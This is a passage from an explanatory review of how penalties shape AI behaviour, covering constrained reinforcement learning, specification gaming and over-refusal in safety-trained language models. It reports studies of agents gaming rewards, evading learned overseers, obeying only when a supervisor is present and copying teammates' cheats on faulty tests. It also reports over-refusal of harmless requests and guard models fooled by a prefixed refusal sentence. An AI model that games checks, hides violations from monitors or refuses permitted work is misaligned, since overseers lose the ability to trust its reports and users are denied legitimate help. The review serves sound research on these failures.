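With large penalties, the half-cheetah's violations fell sharply at first, then rose again between about 100,000 and 500,000 steps, along with its reward. Hu and colleagues attribute this rise to the population, which had no reason to avoid high torque and kept filling the training data with it. This fits the idea that agents get stuck for lack of experience, since the penalised agent took up the task again when others kept attempting it. However, it did so by using more torque rather than by learning to run within the limit.

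None of these experiments separates the three mechanisms. An experiment could do so by training an agent under a small penalty until it is competent, then raising the penalty to its full value. If the agent keeps attempting the task, the task is still worth doing under the full penalty, and an agent that gave up under that penalty got stuck during training before it became competent. Knox and colleagues suggested this schedule for collision penalties to train better drivers, but it could also be used to diagnose why agents stop.

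### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A common reply to all this is that nobody should choose L by hand. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit d on the average amount of violation, C, and asks for the policy with the highest return, R, that stays within it. The standard method turns this back into a penalty problem:

min over L ≥ 0 of max over policies of [R − L(C − d)]

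If a policy exceeds the limit, C − d is positive, and a large enough L makes the policy unattractive. If a policy is below the limit, any positive L would add a bonus for unused allowance, so the minimising value of L is zero. When the limit binds, the right L is the value just large enough to keep the agent within it, called a Lagrange multiplier.

Training searches for the policy and the price together. After each round, it updates L by

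L ← max(0, L + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, an agent whose violations average 35 sees L rise by 0.1, and an agent whose violations average 15 sees it fall by 0.1. L has to change slowly, so that the policy has time to respond to each new price. Tessler and colleagues started L at zero in their robot experiments and gave it a step size of 0.0000005, compared with 0.0003 for the policy.

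Some robots did much better with the self-adjusting penalty. The swimmer earned a reward of 73 while staying within the torque limit, compared with 12 under the only fixed penalty that kept it within the limit. The half-cheetah earned 1,547 instead of roughly nothing, although it ended slightly over the limit. The humanoid met the limit only with the self-adjusting penalty. Tessler and colleagues also tested a simulated Mars rover that had to find a short path without hitting rocks. It learned faster and more steadily with their method than with a more direct way of solving the same constrained problem.

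The walker is an exception. Without a penalty, it used 24.6% torque, which was already within the limit, and earned 3,364. With the self-adjusting penalty it earned 592, less than the 824 with a fixed penalty of 0.1. Its torque may have exceeded the limit early in training and pushed L up before it had learned to walk.

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method ends with a policy that satisfies the limit, but they don't prove that this policy does the task well. To show that one of the assumptions is reasonable, they give the example of a robot that applies no torque. This motionless robot would meet the proof's guarantee without doing the task.

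A self-adjusting penalty can lead an agent that has stopped attempting the task to try again. Suppose the agent beside the hazard stays put because the penalty L is 200, and the designer allows one slip per 100 episodes. The agent's violations are below that limit, so L falls. Once L drops below about 94, the trip is worth making again, even for a beginner that slips on 2% of its steps.

The self-adjusting penalty can fail in two ways. First, it grows fastest when the agent is least skilled. While the beginner is making trips, it slips in almost 10% of episodes, so L rises nearly nine times as fast as it falls when the agent stays put. Second, and more seriously, if the designer allows no violations (d = 0), C − d can never be negative. L can then rise but never fall, so an agent that has given up gets no new reason to try. The self-adjusting penalty therefore works best for rules that tolerate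 some violations, such as a limit on average torque. For an absolute ban, it may be no better than a fixed penalty.

The size of the penalty needed to keep an agent within a limit also depends on what is penalized. The standard method penalizes every unit of violation, even when the total is within the limit. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues compare this with penalizing only runs that exceed the limit. In a simplified version of their example, one route earns a reward of 8 with 5 units of violation, another earns 3 with 3 units, and the limit is 4. If L is the penalty per unit and every unit is penalized, the agent prefers the second route when 3 − 3L is greater than 8 − 5L, which requires L above 2.5. When only runs over the limit are penalized, the agent compares 3 with 8 − 5L, and any L above 1 is enough.

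The agent needs its total cost so far to know whether it is over the limit, so Jiang and colleagues add that total to what it observes. Their method also lowers L by 5% whenever all of a set of recent runs stayed within the limit, which makes the agent less cautious over time. But the agent doesn't find the best policy in the example under either form of penalty. A limit of 4 on the average cost would allow it to alternate between the routes and earn 5.5 per run. Instead, it switches all at once, as in Massiani and colleagues' example of a designer who accepts some risk. If L is below the tipping point, the agent always takes the higher-cost route and exceeds the limit, and if L is above it, the agent always takes the lower-cost route and earns 3.

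### Why self-adjusting penalties overshoot

The update rule adds up past violations, so L depends on what the agent used to do as well as what it does now. Suppose, with η = 0.01, an agent is 10 over the limit for 50 updates. L rises by 5. If the agent then improves until it is 5 under the limit, L falls by 0.05 per update and takes 100 updates to return to its starting value. During that time, violations the agent no longer commits keep L high, and the agent becomes over-cautious. When L falls too low, the violations return.

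*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable the results can be. The team trained four simulated robots to move under a speed limit, with six runs for each method. On the half-cheetah, where the limit on total violations was 450, a standard method with a self-adjusting penalty had an average return of 3,303 (95% confidence interval ±1,634) and an average of 515 violations (±294). The average return is respectable, but a designer who trained a single robot this way would have little idea what return or how many violations to expect.

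Yang and colleagues' own method starts to penalise the agent before it reaches the limit, while it can still respond. The pressure grows roughly in inverse proportion to the remaining allowance, then levels off close to the limit so that it never becomes infinite. On the half-cheetah, this method had an average return of 3,747 ± 167, with violations of 432 ± 16. The average return rose by only 13%, but the interval around it became about ten times narrower. The method also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, so the early penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

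*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a method that gives the agent a small bonus for staying within the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. If x is the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty is x when x is positive and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative. A negative penalty is a bonus, and it can never exceed α, however far the agent stays below the limit. Hazra and colleagues chose this shape to prevent over-caution. If the bonus kept growing, the agent might do best to stay as far from the limit as possible and never reach its goal. They illustrate the danger with a robot that has to cross a pond, but they did not measure how often it happens.

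*CSPO* keeps the ordinary self-adjusting penalty and adds a correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit. The effective penalty becomes

L + α(C − d)/‖∇C‖²

where ‖∇C‖ measures how sharply violations respond to small changes in the network's weights. If they respond sharply, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. If they hardly respond, the correction has to be stronger. As soon as the agent is back within the limit, the correction disappears, so unlike L it has no memory of past violations.

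All of these methods reintroduce a number that someone has to choose. Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for different groups of tasks. On the half-cheetah and the humanoid, 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations. *CSPO* has a different parameter, also called α, which is set to 0.85 for walking and running robots and 0.3 for navigation, though one version sets it automatically. Tuning α may well be easier than tuning L, because α has a narrower useful range, but the designer still has to choose how cautious the agent should be.

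### Do dedicated methods beat simple penalties?

Some algorithms restrict each training update to policies they predict will be safe, rather than relying on a penalty alone. This takes more computation. *CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine tasks, with five runs for each and average violations limited to 25. The simplest self-adjusting penalty, PPO-Lag, stayed within the limit on five tasks. The table compares PPO-Lag on those five tasks with C-TRPO, which restricts its updates, and CPPO-PID, which adjusts L with a control rule meant to damp oscillation. It shows returns, with violations in brackets.

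| Task | PPO-Lag | C-TRPO | CPPO-PID | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Half-cheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,749 (15.3) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Reaching a button | 9.1 (24.1) | 6.5 (28.9) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Reaching a goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 19.3 (24.8) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

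The simple method did better than C-TRPO on both navigation tasks, and far better than CPPO-PID, which was designed to fix the simple method's main weakness. It did much worse than both on the half-cheetah and the hopper. Its small lead over C-TRPO on the ant is within the margin of error. On the other four tasks it exceeded the limit, by 5.5 on the swimmer and by less than 2 on the other three. It is a reasonable method to try first, but its results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another.

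A well-chosen fixed penalty can work as well as a self-adjusting one. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the ant, a fixed penalty of 0.001 did about as well as both the self-adjusting penalty and their new method. On the hopper and the swimmer, though, only their method kept within the torque limit. The 0.001 penalty was also the best of the eight values they tried, so finding it took many training runs. That many runs are practical in a simulator, but much less so on a real robot that can break.

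## How do agents reduce the penalty without obeying the rule?

An agent that stops attempting its task still obeys the rule, but other agents lower the penalty without serving the rule's purpose, and some break the rule to do it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the general pattern as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The agent is usually following the best policy for its reward, or at least the best that training has found so far, rather than malfunctioning.

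### Ending the episode early

Suppose a simulated car loses 0.5 for each step it spends on the road, an episode lasts 5,000 steps, and a crash carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. By crashing at step 100, the car takes the penalty of 1 but avoids 4,900 further losses of 0.5, or 2,450 in total. Unless arriving earns a large reward, the car's best option is to crash at step 1.

More generally, if n steps remain and each carries a penalty of c, the agent scores higher by crashing whenever the crash penalty L is less than cn. To keep this car going from step 100, the crash penalty would have to exceed 2,450. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all the future losses together are worth at most 0.5/0.01 = 50, so a penalty just above 50 would be enough. A designer who wants to keep the per-step penalty because it makes the car hurry can also subtract the penalties for the remaining steps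 when the car crashes, so that crashing avoids none of them. Knox and colleagues found this mistake in most of the published driving rewards they checked, which scored a crash above staying parked.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that small language models learned something similar. The experiments adapted grid puzzles from 2017 so that a language model reads the grid as text and replies with a move. In one puzzle, the model has to reach a goal on an island. It loses 1 point per step, and stepping into the water ends the episode. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water.

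The training method compared four attempts at a time and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If three attempts wander for 50 steps and the fourth reaches the water after 5, the fourth loses 45 fewer points to step penalties, so training makes the walk to the water more likely. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, and the models seem to have misidentified the water as the goal. Drowning was the best policy these models had tried, but reaching the goal would have scored higher, at about 45. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs with models of that size did not do so reliably.

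A well-known case from the video game Road Runner has a similar explanation. The player runs from a coyote and collects points along the way. Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1, which sends them back over part of that level. The agents earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, though a skilled player would score more by moving on. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases, instead says the agent dies to avoid losing on Level 2.

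### Stalling

The car crashed because the agent was penalized for the time it took. Without that penalty, an agent that expects a loss does best to delay it forever.

The usual example, also listed in *Specification Gaming Examples*, is a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play old Nintendo games. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and stayed paused. No one had penalised the program for losing. It used a recording of a human player to identify which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise during play, then searched for button presses that would make them rise. When the next piece would have ended the game, pausing was the best sequence it could find. In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a good move, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing was useful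 there, so a designer can't treat every pause as evasion.

A limit on resources can have the same effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, a system for repairing faulty software limited how much processor time its programs could use, and it produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program does no computation, so it never reaches the limit.

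A penalty on each time step discourages stalling, but it can make crashing the better option again. Suppose the same car can also stand still indefinitely, and each step carries a penalty of 0.5, with γ = 0.99. Standing still forever then gives a total discounted penalty of 50, and crashing at once gives a penalty of L. If L = 1, the car crashes. If L = 100, it stands still unless it expects driving to give a total discounted penalty below 50. The size of L determines which evasion is better, but whether the car evades depends on how well it expects to do by driving.

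### Satisfying the sensor instead of the rule

Training penalizes an agent only when a detector registers a violation. The detector may be a contact sensor, a few lines of code or a second model acting as judge. If what it measures differs from what the rule requires, the agent learns to score well on the measurement. A judge model, for instance, may reward wording that sounds like a refusal.

Lehman and colleagues recount a 1997 experiment in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score got worse as the forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot rose. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and anything larger rolled over to zero. The evolved software braked so violently that the force registered as zero, so a landing that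 would have destroyed the aircraft was scored as the gentlest possible.

In the game Q\*bert, an evolved player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform and jumped with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but, because of a bug, didn't count the player's fall as a lost life, so the player could repeat this until time ran out.

These were gaps in hand-written code, and a programmer could close them once they were known. A learned detector can have many more gaps, and training will push the agent towards them. Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths in Road Runner with a network trained to imitate a human overseer. It blocked any move it classified as fatal on Level 1, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. Deaths stayed rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent began to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for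 the coyote. Scenes in that corner look unlike the rest of the game, so the network presumably failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose to almost the rate of an agent with no oversight.

Random exploration eventually produced a death that the network missed, the agent earned extra points by replaying the level, and training reinforced the behavior that led to those points. Nothing in this agent represented the network or tried to deceive it. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the network's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. Better detection cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

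Gaming a penalty is also harder to notice than gaming a reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the case behind OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, an agent circled through the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Its score kept growing, and a quick look at a replay showed why. But a penalty can't fall below zero, which is also what an obedient agent receives. Feldt had a clue because the task was hard and the solutions came too quickly, but on an easier task, a broken sensor and a well-behaved agent would have produced the same numbers.

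### Why a larger penalty can make hiding worthwhile

If a violation carries a penalty L and a detector catches it with probability q, the expected penalty is qL. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968. In his account, as summarised in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), a rational person obeys when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of the violation. Someone who wants more obedience can therefore raise either the penalty or the chance of catching violators. Raising the penalty is usually easier, and a designer can do it by changing one number.

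The two are no longer interchangeable once the agent can influence q. Lowering q by one percentage point reduces the expected penalty by L/100, which is 0.1 when L is 10 and 10 when L is 1,000. The effort of hiding a violation does not depend on L. A larger penalty therefore makes violations less attractive but also increases the incentive to hide them.

Suppose breaking a rule earns 10, obeying it earns nothing, and a detected violation carries a penalty of L. An open violation has a 50% chance of detection. The agent can spend effort worth 2 to hide the violation, which cuts that chance to 1%. Its expected reward is 10 − 0.5L for an open violation and 8 − 0.01L for a hidden one.

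| Penalty L | Break the rule openly | Break it and hide | Best choice | Detected violations per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Break openly | 50 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.9 | Hide | 1 |
| 100 | −40 | 7.0 | Hide | 1 |
| 1,000 | −490 | −2.0 | Obey | 0 |

If the agent couldn't hide its violations, any penalty L above 20 would stop them. Because it can hide them, L has to exceed 800. When L is between about 4 and 800, the agent breaks the rule at every opportunity, and the detector catches one violation in a hundred. A designer who raised L from 2 to 100 and counted only detected violations would see a 98% drop and would have no reason to investigate further.

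Setting L at 1,000 would work in this example, but it would fail against an agent that could hide perfectly, since no penalty matters when q is zero. A penalty that large can also discourage harmless actions. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, a penalty of 1,000 lowers their average reward by 10, and the agent will give up every harmless action worth less than 10. Better detection avoids this problem, as long as it doesn't also raise the rate of false alarms. If the detector caught 40% of hidden violations instead of 1%, a penalty just above 20 would again be enough.

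Designers can protect honest agents from false alarms by forgiving a few of them, but then a dishonest agent can use up the allowance. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) works this out for AI merchants that lose reputation when customers complain. Let q be the chance that a false claim draws a complaint, and e the chance that an honest one does. The system forgives complaints up to a rate of e(1 + m), where m is a safety margin. A merchant that lies in a fraction f of its claims draws complaints at a rate of e + f(q − e), so it escapes any penalty as long as

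f ≤ me/(q − e)

L does not appear in this formula, so a harsher penalty would not make this merchant lie any less. Detection does matter, because the harm that the ideal liar could do to customers rose from 0.023 to 0.088 on the study's scale when q fell to 0.3. It rose to 0.125 when false complaints became four times as common. A language model told to exploit the allowance did so clumsily. It lied in 47% to 77% of cases and ruined its reputation, but it still did far more harm than the ideal liar would have.

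Lehman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the penalty was deletion, about the most severe there is. Ofria was studying small self-copying programs that mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system tested the new program in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria made the inputs random, and the programs then evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up copying. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it copied itself faster afterwards. Even with deletion as the penalty, the programs that spread were those whose faster copying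 the test missed. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment, where the programs had no separate test to pass.

An agent that can choose where it acts can avoid the penalty without hiding violations, by going where they aren't punished. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning systematically picked the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

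Penalties can also fail when people cannot hide their violations. Okamoto and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a fine for collecting children late from daycare led to more late collections. Parents apparently treated the fine as a price for being allowed to be late. An agent trained on reward alone can treat a penalty only as an amount to weigh against other rewards. A language model may be different because it learns from a great deal of human writing about rules before it is penalised, but Okamoto and colleagues say earlier work had not systematically tested which theory of human compliance fits such models.

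*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that, in some experiments, penalising detected misconduct has taught language models to hide it.

### Evidence from language-model agents

In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The model can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses reward for crossing only if one is. A separate score, which the model never receives, counts the violation whether or not a supervisor is present.

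Four existing models played without any training on the puzzle. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the reward it received and 13.4 on the hidden score, and the other three had gaps of similar size. All four took the short path whether or not a supervisor was present, and their prompts did not describe any rule or reward. So although the gap is good evidence that the reward missed many violations, it gives little reason to think the models were taking advantage of that.

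Çağatan and Zhao then trained a family of smaller models on the puzzle. These started with low scores and no gap, so any later gap came from the training. In the two smallest models, the reward rose sharply while the hidden score stayed near zero. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, though its run ended before training had fully settled. A reward of 40 is roughly the maximum, so this model can't have lost much to the supervisor's penalty, yet its hidden score shows it was still crossing the tile. This would fit a model that obeys only under supervision, which is the best policy for the reward it received.

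Çağatan and Zhao themselves attribute the gap to poor exploration. They say the models found the short path at once and settled on it before discovering a safe route. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Giving the model a longer record of its own moves didn't help, and neither did a bonus for random choices. Each explanation could be true of different models, and breaking down the crossings by whether a supervisor was present would help distinguish the two explanations.

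A model can also get a good safety score by accident. In another puzzle, one model scored well for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

Vaid studied what happens when agents see other agents caught cheating. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated as well.

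Knowing that a teammate had been punished for cheating deterred some agents from copying the cheat. When agents saw a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 96% copied it. That fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later reversed the decision and penalised the teammate.

Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheating shows agents how to cheat as well as what the group tolerates. Rejecting the teammate's submission signals that the group doesn't tolerate cheating, but agents can still see how to produce code that passes the faulty test, which an honest agent lacks. The agents also had little to lose by cheating. In most of the experiments, the automatic check labelled a submission as rejected if it failed any test, and correct code always failed one, so honest agents would have received the same label as agents caught cheating.

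Explaining the problem reduced cheating more than notice of an audit did, though in a different set-up. When the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do so. A chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that to 18. The choice of model mattered even more. Most of these experiments used one small OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

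Neither study isolates the effect of penalty size. Çağatan and Zhao varied the training method, the prompts and the models but not the penalties. Vaid's models had fixed weights, so they weren't trained on any penalty and only read about what had happened to a teammate. Both studies do count violations independently of the detector behind the penalty, which is the hardest part of an experiment on penalty size. Someone could train the same model under several values of L and compare that count with the number of violations the detector catches. If the derivation above is right, detected violations should fall faster than actual ones as L grows, at least for a model that has some way to avoid detection.

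## Why do language models trained against harmful answers refuse harmless requests?

A language model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, just as a robot that never moves never hits anything. But developers want a model that refuses to help someone plan a burglary and still helps a burglary victim write to their insurer. Refusing harmless requests, such as the victim's, is called over-refusal.

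### Why refusing is the easiest way to score well

Developers can teach a model to avoid harmful answers without using rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to imitate the refusals. The weight they give these examples has much the same effect as the penalty L. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. The score may come from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Some developers instead use fixed rules, such as a check for particular phrases. Others use a judge, a second language model that classifies each answer as safe or harmful.

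Suppose every training prompt is harmful and every safe answer earns a reward of 1. The model can then earn 1 on every prompt by refusing with the same stock sentence. A careful answer that gives general information and leaves out the dangerous details can also earn 1, but the model would have to work out a different one for each prompt, and the judge would flag some of them. Because training includes no harmless requests, nothing discourages the model from refusing those too.

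When training includes harmless prompts, the model forgoes reward by refusing them. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless request earns g, an answer to a harmful request loses L, and a refusal earns 0. With g = 1 and L = 9, the model should answer only if the probability that the request is harmful is below an action threshold of 10%. About nine of every ten requests at that threshold are harmless, but the model refuses all ten. These refusals are over-cautious only if L is too large for the actual harm.

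This calculation doesn't explain the silliest refusals, though. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. A model that understands the question should put the probability of harm very close to zero, so it should answer even if L is 999. If it refuses, either its estimate is wrong or training never reached the best policy for its reward.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

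Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that their assistant often refused to discuss questions that were merely controversial, because the people who compared answers for its training had preferred evasive replies when a request was harmful.

Researchers then built tests for unnecessary refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, describes the two best known, XSTest and OR-Bench. Both count refusals of prompts that sound risky but are harmless in context. XSTest is a short set of handwritten prompts. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly reject, and a smaller selection that even strong models tend to refuse. It also includes toxic prompts, so that a model can't score well by answering everything.

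In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on XSTest and the hard OR-Bench prompts, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They also tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | JailbreakBench requests handled safely |
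|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.0% | 73.5% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 24.9% | 80.0% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 30.2% | 37.8% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 15.6% | 97% |

Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four, refused far fewer harmless requests than the Llama-2 models and was just as safe on JailbreakBench. So the same level of safety can come with different rates of over-refusal, at least across models with different training.

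The rates depend heavily on how researchers detect a refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, searched answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 73.5% in the table above. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because when Chen and colleagues checked GPT-5.1 against human annotators on 600 answers, the two refusal rates differed by no more than two percentage points. It is much safer to compare rates within one study than between studies.

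### Harmless words can trigger a refusal

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. One training prompt that Xue and colleagues used is a request for instructions on breaking into an office filing cabinet and stealing documents. Offices, filing cabinets and documents are harmless, and so is the phrase "explain the steps". But when training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, it can link the refusal to any of these harmless cues. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

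To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harmful intent but keep the harmless content. The burglar's question became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. They also made three looser versions of each rewrite. For the burglar's question, the loosest was only about obtaining documents safely from an office. Then they trained a version of Llama 3 that its makers had altered to rarely refuse. One run used only harmful prompts with refusals. In another, ordinary harmless prompts with helpful answers received 80% of the weight.

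| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after harmful-only training | Refused with 20% weight on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rewrite | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused nearly everything, so its results are little help in judging the effect of particular words. The last column is better evidence, because refusals become less common as the wording becomes less like the training prompts. The untrained model refused all four kinds of prompt at about the same low rate, so most of the difference came from training, not from the looser versions sounding more innocent.

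Xue and colleagues also examined a Llama-2 model after similar training. They gave it ordinary user requests from a collection called Koala and compared its internal activations with those for the rewritten prompts. The activations were more similar for requests the model refused than for requests it answered. This fits the explanation, although similarity alone can't show what caused the refusals.

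### Why correct labels don't always prevent it

One possible fix is to train the model on harmless prompts that sound risky, paired with helpful answers. Chen and colleagues trained models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones likely to provoke a refusal, each with an appropriate answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat improved a great deal but still refused 34% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Gemma-7B-it refused fewer XSTest prompts than before, but its refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 38% to 42%.

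Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first involves gradients, which training uses to change the network's weights so that a given answer becomes more likely. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from different harmful examples point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients from helpful answers are more scattered because those answers differ from one another.

For a harmless prompt that sounds risky, define the model's preference for refusing as

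m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A small training step on the harmful examples, with step size η, changes this preference by about

η(a − b)

Here *a* measures how closely the step matches the change that would make the model refuse this prompt, and *b* measures how closely it matches the change that would make the model answer it. Both are inner products of gradients. Chen and colleagues found that steps on the harmful examples matched the change towards refusing more closely than the change towards answering, so each step tends to push the harmless prompt towards refusal. Steps on the correctly labelled examples push the other way, but may be too weak to offset this.

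The second explanation is that the model's later layers partly lose a distinction present in its earlier layers. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from risky-sounding harmless ones, using activations from different layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier picked out the harmful one 86% of the time at layer 13 of 32 but only 68% of the time at layer 29, compared with 50% for guessing.

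Their remedy removes the part of each risky-sounding harmless example's gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the refusal gradients. It also trains the model to keep the two kinds of prompt apart in its last layer. Refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 34% to 23% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 42% to 30% in Gemma, and safety did not decline.

That supports the explanation, but one control experiment is puzzling. Removing ten random directions should change almost nothing, because the weights can move in millions of directions. Yet it raised refusals of the hard prompts from 34% to 40%. Something besides the refusal directions seems to affect the results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose.

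### Judges that approve of anything resembling a refusal

A judge can also learn to take the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data behind several safety guards, which are models that filter harmful content. One widely used dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

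Those labels are mostly right, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a response can open with a refusal and then give the dangerous information anyway, and the training data contains few or no examples of that. Feng and colleagues added sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. A guard called WildGuard had flagged 67% of the original responses as harmful. For more than half of those, at least one of the three refusal sentences changed its verdict to "unharmful". Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, hardly ever did.

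A more complete refusal had a stronger effect. "I apologize" changed the verdict on 7% of all harmful responses, and "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" on 38%. The words "fulfill your request" alone changed none, so the guard responded to the meaning of the sentence as well as its vocabulary.

Two guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, were much harder to fool. This may be because the dataset's makers added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering other help, but the guards differ in other ways too. Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining by suppressing a small set of internal components. Across seven guards, this cut the average share of harmful responses that a refusal sentence could disguise from 16% to 3%.

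They did not use any of these guards to train another model, but training with a judge that never flags refusals would push a model towards refusing, because only answers could be wrongly penalised. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers to risky-sounding questions, any penalty L above 20 would, on average, outweigh a reward of 1 for being helpful. The model might also learn to game the judge, as it could any faulty detector, by writing a refusal and then answering the harmful question anyway.

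### Does a larger penalty cause more over-refusal?

Safety training clearly can increase over-refusal. Besides the experiments on refusal triggers, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) identified the training examples that most influenced refusals in the model OLMo2-7B and rewrote their responses. Putting more refusals in those responses made the model safer on several tests but noticeably worse on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. Because the prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that the changed responses caused the effect.

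Whether a larger penalty causes more over-refusal is a separate question, and testing it requires experiments that vary the penalty or something similar. Chen and colleagues came close to this by reducing only the weight on harmful examples in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first column of results averages five tests of over-refusal, including XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Weight on harmful examples | Harmless requests refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Unsafe answers on JailbreakBench |
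|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 34.0% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 32.4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 31.4% | 14% |

Halving the weight prevented one in seven refusals but more than tripled the number of unsafe answers. This is a poor trade-off, and it suggests that excessive weight was not the main reason this model over-refused. However, the training set included 100 harmless but risky-sounding prompts with helpful answers, and the weight might matter more without them.

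In the refusal-trigger experiment, the model refused 100% of the closest harmless rewrites when the weight on harmful prompts was 1, and 71% when it was 0.2. But training at a weight of 1 included no harmless prompts, so the drop may not be due to the weight alone. A low weight also doesn't solve the problem, since the model still refused most of these harmless requests.

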